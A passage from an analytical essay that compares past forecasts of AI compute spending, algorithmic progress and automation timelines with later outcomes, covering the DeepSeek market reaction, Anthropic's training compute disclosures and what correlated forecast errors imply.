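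The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general habit of expecting slow technological change therefore doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. Those forecasts probably came from a belief about AI in particular, which makes it more plausible that the same belief lowered their spending forecasts.

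### Whether the errors ran in the same direction

Alexander writes that Cotra's smaller errors "all shared the same direction" as the large one. Crox's comparison has four inputs: spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and algorithmic progress. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all four would fall on the same side one time in eight, so the pattern is suggestive but could easily be luck. The direction of the spending error also depends on whether growth or level is compared, since Cotra's growth rate was a little low while her level for 2025 was about double the actual figure.

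Some of these errors probably go together, because many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. Someone who underestimates the growth of training runs is therefore likely to underestimate algorithmic progress too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind modern language models, at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

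Computation for experiments also links the two inputs. Whitfill and colleagues used a ratio of 0.95 for OpenAI. At that ratio, the shortfall of 0.11 in physical computation would explain about 0.10 of the 0.36 in algorithmic progress. This assumes that computation for experiments exceeded its forecast by as much as computation for the largest run did. The excess was probably greater for experiments, so the true share could be larger.

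The evidence above concerns links among the inputs that determine how much compute developers can afford. The link between spending and the compute requirement is harder to check because nobody knows the requirement yet. Crox's review comes closest to checking it because it revised the forecasts of both.

Crox raised the growth of effective compute in Davidson's model from about 2.5x to about 12x a year. These figures differ a little from Alexander's because the starting points differ. Crox also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute, so his estimate implied that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

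| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of inputs | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by less than the sum of their separate effects, because faster growth saves less time when the gap is smaller.

The evidence for the two changes overlaps. Models that could do some useful research work in 2024 were a reason to lower the compute requirement, and useful models also gave companies a reason to invest more. A forecaster who lowered the requirement but kept Davidson's original growth rates would have got a date more than three years later.

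Crox also thought that spending near $1 trillion was unlikely unless AI appeared very close to AGI. The review therefore slows the growth of computation in its central scenario. Its conservative scenario combines a requirement of 10^35 FLOP with a severe slowdown, so the data centres for training the models of 2035 cost only about $15 billion. Its aggressive scenario combines a lower requirement with no slowdown. These scenarios pair higher requirements with lower spending, although Crox noted that another conservative scenario could have a higher requirement and more spending.

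### DeepSeek and the price of training

In January 2025, news of cheaper training reached investors suddenly, which made their reaction visible. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its V3 model a month earlier. Epoch AI reports that the final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours in 2024 to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of broadly similar ability.

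DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, on 20 January. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. Many investors apparently concluded that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, meaning they expected the price elasticity of demand to be below 1. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued the opposite the same day, citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total consumption.

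The companies that buy the chips did not cut their spending plans. Three days before Nvidia's shares fell, Meta had announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, and in April it raised this to $64 billion to $72 billion. Alphabet announced about $75 billion on 4 February, and Amazon announced about $100 billion two days later. The four companies' combined spending rose about 70% that year. By July, Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before its shares fell.

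This episode is decent evidence against the view that cheaper training quickly lowers total spending, but much weaker evidence that cheaper training raises it. If better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance by a factor of three while spending rose by a factor of 1.7, the formula gives an elasticity (ε) of about 1.5. That estimate is unreliable because demand was also growing for other reasons, and Microsoft and Meta had made their plans before the market reacted. Companies also can't redesign a year of construction in two weeks.

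According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI found that it could get more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, than from another very large training run on text prediction. Some of the tournament's teams had expected better methods to keep the largest training run small. They were right about GPT-5, even though total investment rose faster than almost anyone had forecast.

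### Better models from smaller runs

The newest evidence suggests that algorithmic progress is even faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. They measured how much capability rises with computation within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stays the same. When a model scored higher than this relationship predicted for its computation, they attributed the difference to better algorithms.

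Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, twice the rate in Alexander's comparison. At that rate, algorithms would account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 points that the best models gain each year on this scale. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, mostly because the estimated effect of computation differs among the three Llama families. The central estimates are a factor of five a year with the first family, four with the second and 20 with Llama 3.1.

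Ho and colleagues explain that earlier studies had trouble separating the effects of computation and algorithms on model performance because the two improved together. A forecaster who uses these data to correct one input may therefore be correcting for an error in the other.

The rate also depends on whether one measures progress in matching existing capabilities or in reaching new ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a capability some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A timelines model needs the slower rate at which new capabilities first become affordable. The catch-up rate is more useful for judging how long a developer can profit from an expensive training run before rivals copy the result.

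In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

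At Grok 4's price per FLOP, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, or about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Cotra's path gives about $1.3 billion for the largest run of 2026, while the superforecasters' median for the largest run of 2030 was $100 million. Their forecast was far too low for the largest run, as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 had already shown, but it roughly matches what many frontier models cost to train.

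The most expensive run may not produce the best model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137, while its reasoning model o3 scored 149 despite being worse at text prediction. Three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at text prediction but scored 130, 133 and 140. Test settings varied between models, so small differences in score may mean little.

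#### The largest run as a measure of spending

These findings are a problem for any model that represents spending by the cost of one training run. Suppose the compute requirement is low, investors notice, and they give a developer ten times as much money. The developer might spend most of it on experiments, reinforcement learning environments and chips to serve customers, and train its next model for the same $100 million. A modeller who tracked only the largest run would conclude that the low requirement had no effect on spending. Better methods might even make the run cheaper, and then the correlation between the requirement and spending would appear positive.

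The extra money would bring the date forward anyway by improving algorithms. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A modeller can keep the largest training run in the equation, but should then make algorithmic progress depend on a developer's total research computation and link that total to the compute requirement.

Algorithmic progress may also respond directly to AI progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that progress could speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. There is already some evidence of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that capabilities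 were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to three times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. If this continues, the cost of the largest run will become an even poorer guide to the date.

### What one history can show about beliefs

Suppose a modeller considers two views of the tournament equally likely. In the first, the forecasters' errors about spending and AI progress are unrelated. In the second, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because both depend partly on how hard the forecasters thought transformative AI would be to achieve. Suppose also that spending and AI progress both turn out higher than forecast. This would happen one time in four if the errors were unrelated and one time in three if they were correlated, so the probability of the second view rises from 50% to only 57%.

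Larger surprises are stronger evidence, so if each outcome had been two standard deviations above its forecast, the probability would rise to about 81%. But judging by the superforecasters' own percentiles, the cost of GPT-4.5 was almost six standard deviations above their median for 2024. An error that large mostly means that their range was too narrow, so it isn't very strong evidence of a correlation.

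Looking at more years adds little evidence about the link, because spending and capabilities both rose almost every year from 2020 to 2026, and any two quantities that keep rising will be correlated. The correlation could also have several causes. Useful products may have attracted money, money may have paid for better products, or the success of ChatGPT may have changed people's views of both spending and capabilities at once. Only the first explanation matches the revenue argument for linking low compute requirements to high spending.

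The tournament's individual forecasts would be more informative, because the Forecasting Research Institute could use them to check whether the participants who expected the least spending also expected the least progress on the benchmarks. This would still compare different people, while the 2023 commenter asked what one forecaster would change after accepting a lower compute requirement.

A good short-range record also doesn't show which forecasters are right about the long run. The institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The best spending forecasters may therefore disagree about the compute requirement as much as everyone else.
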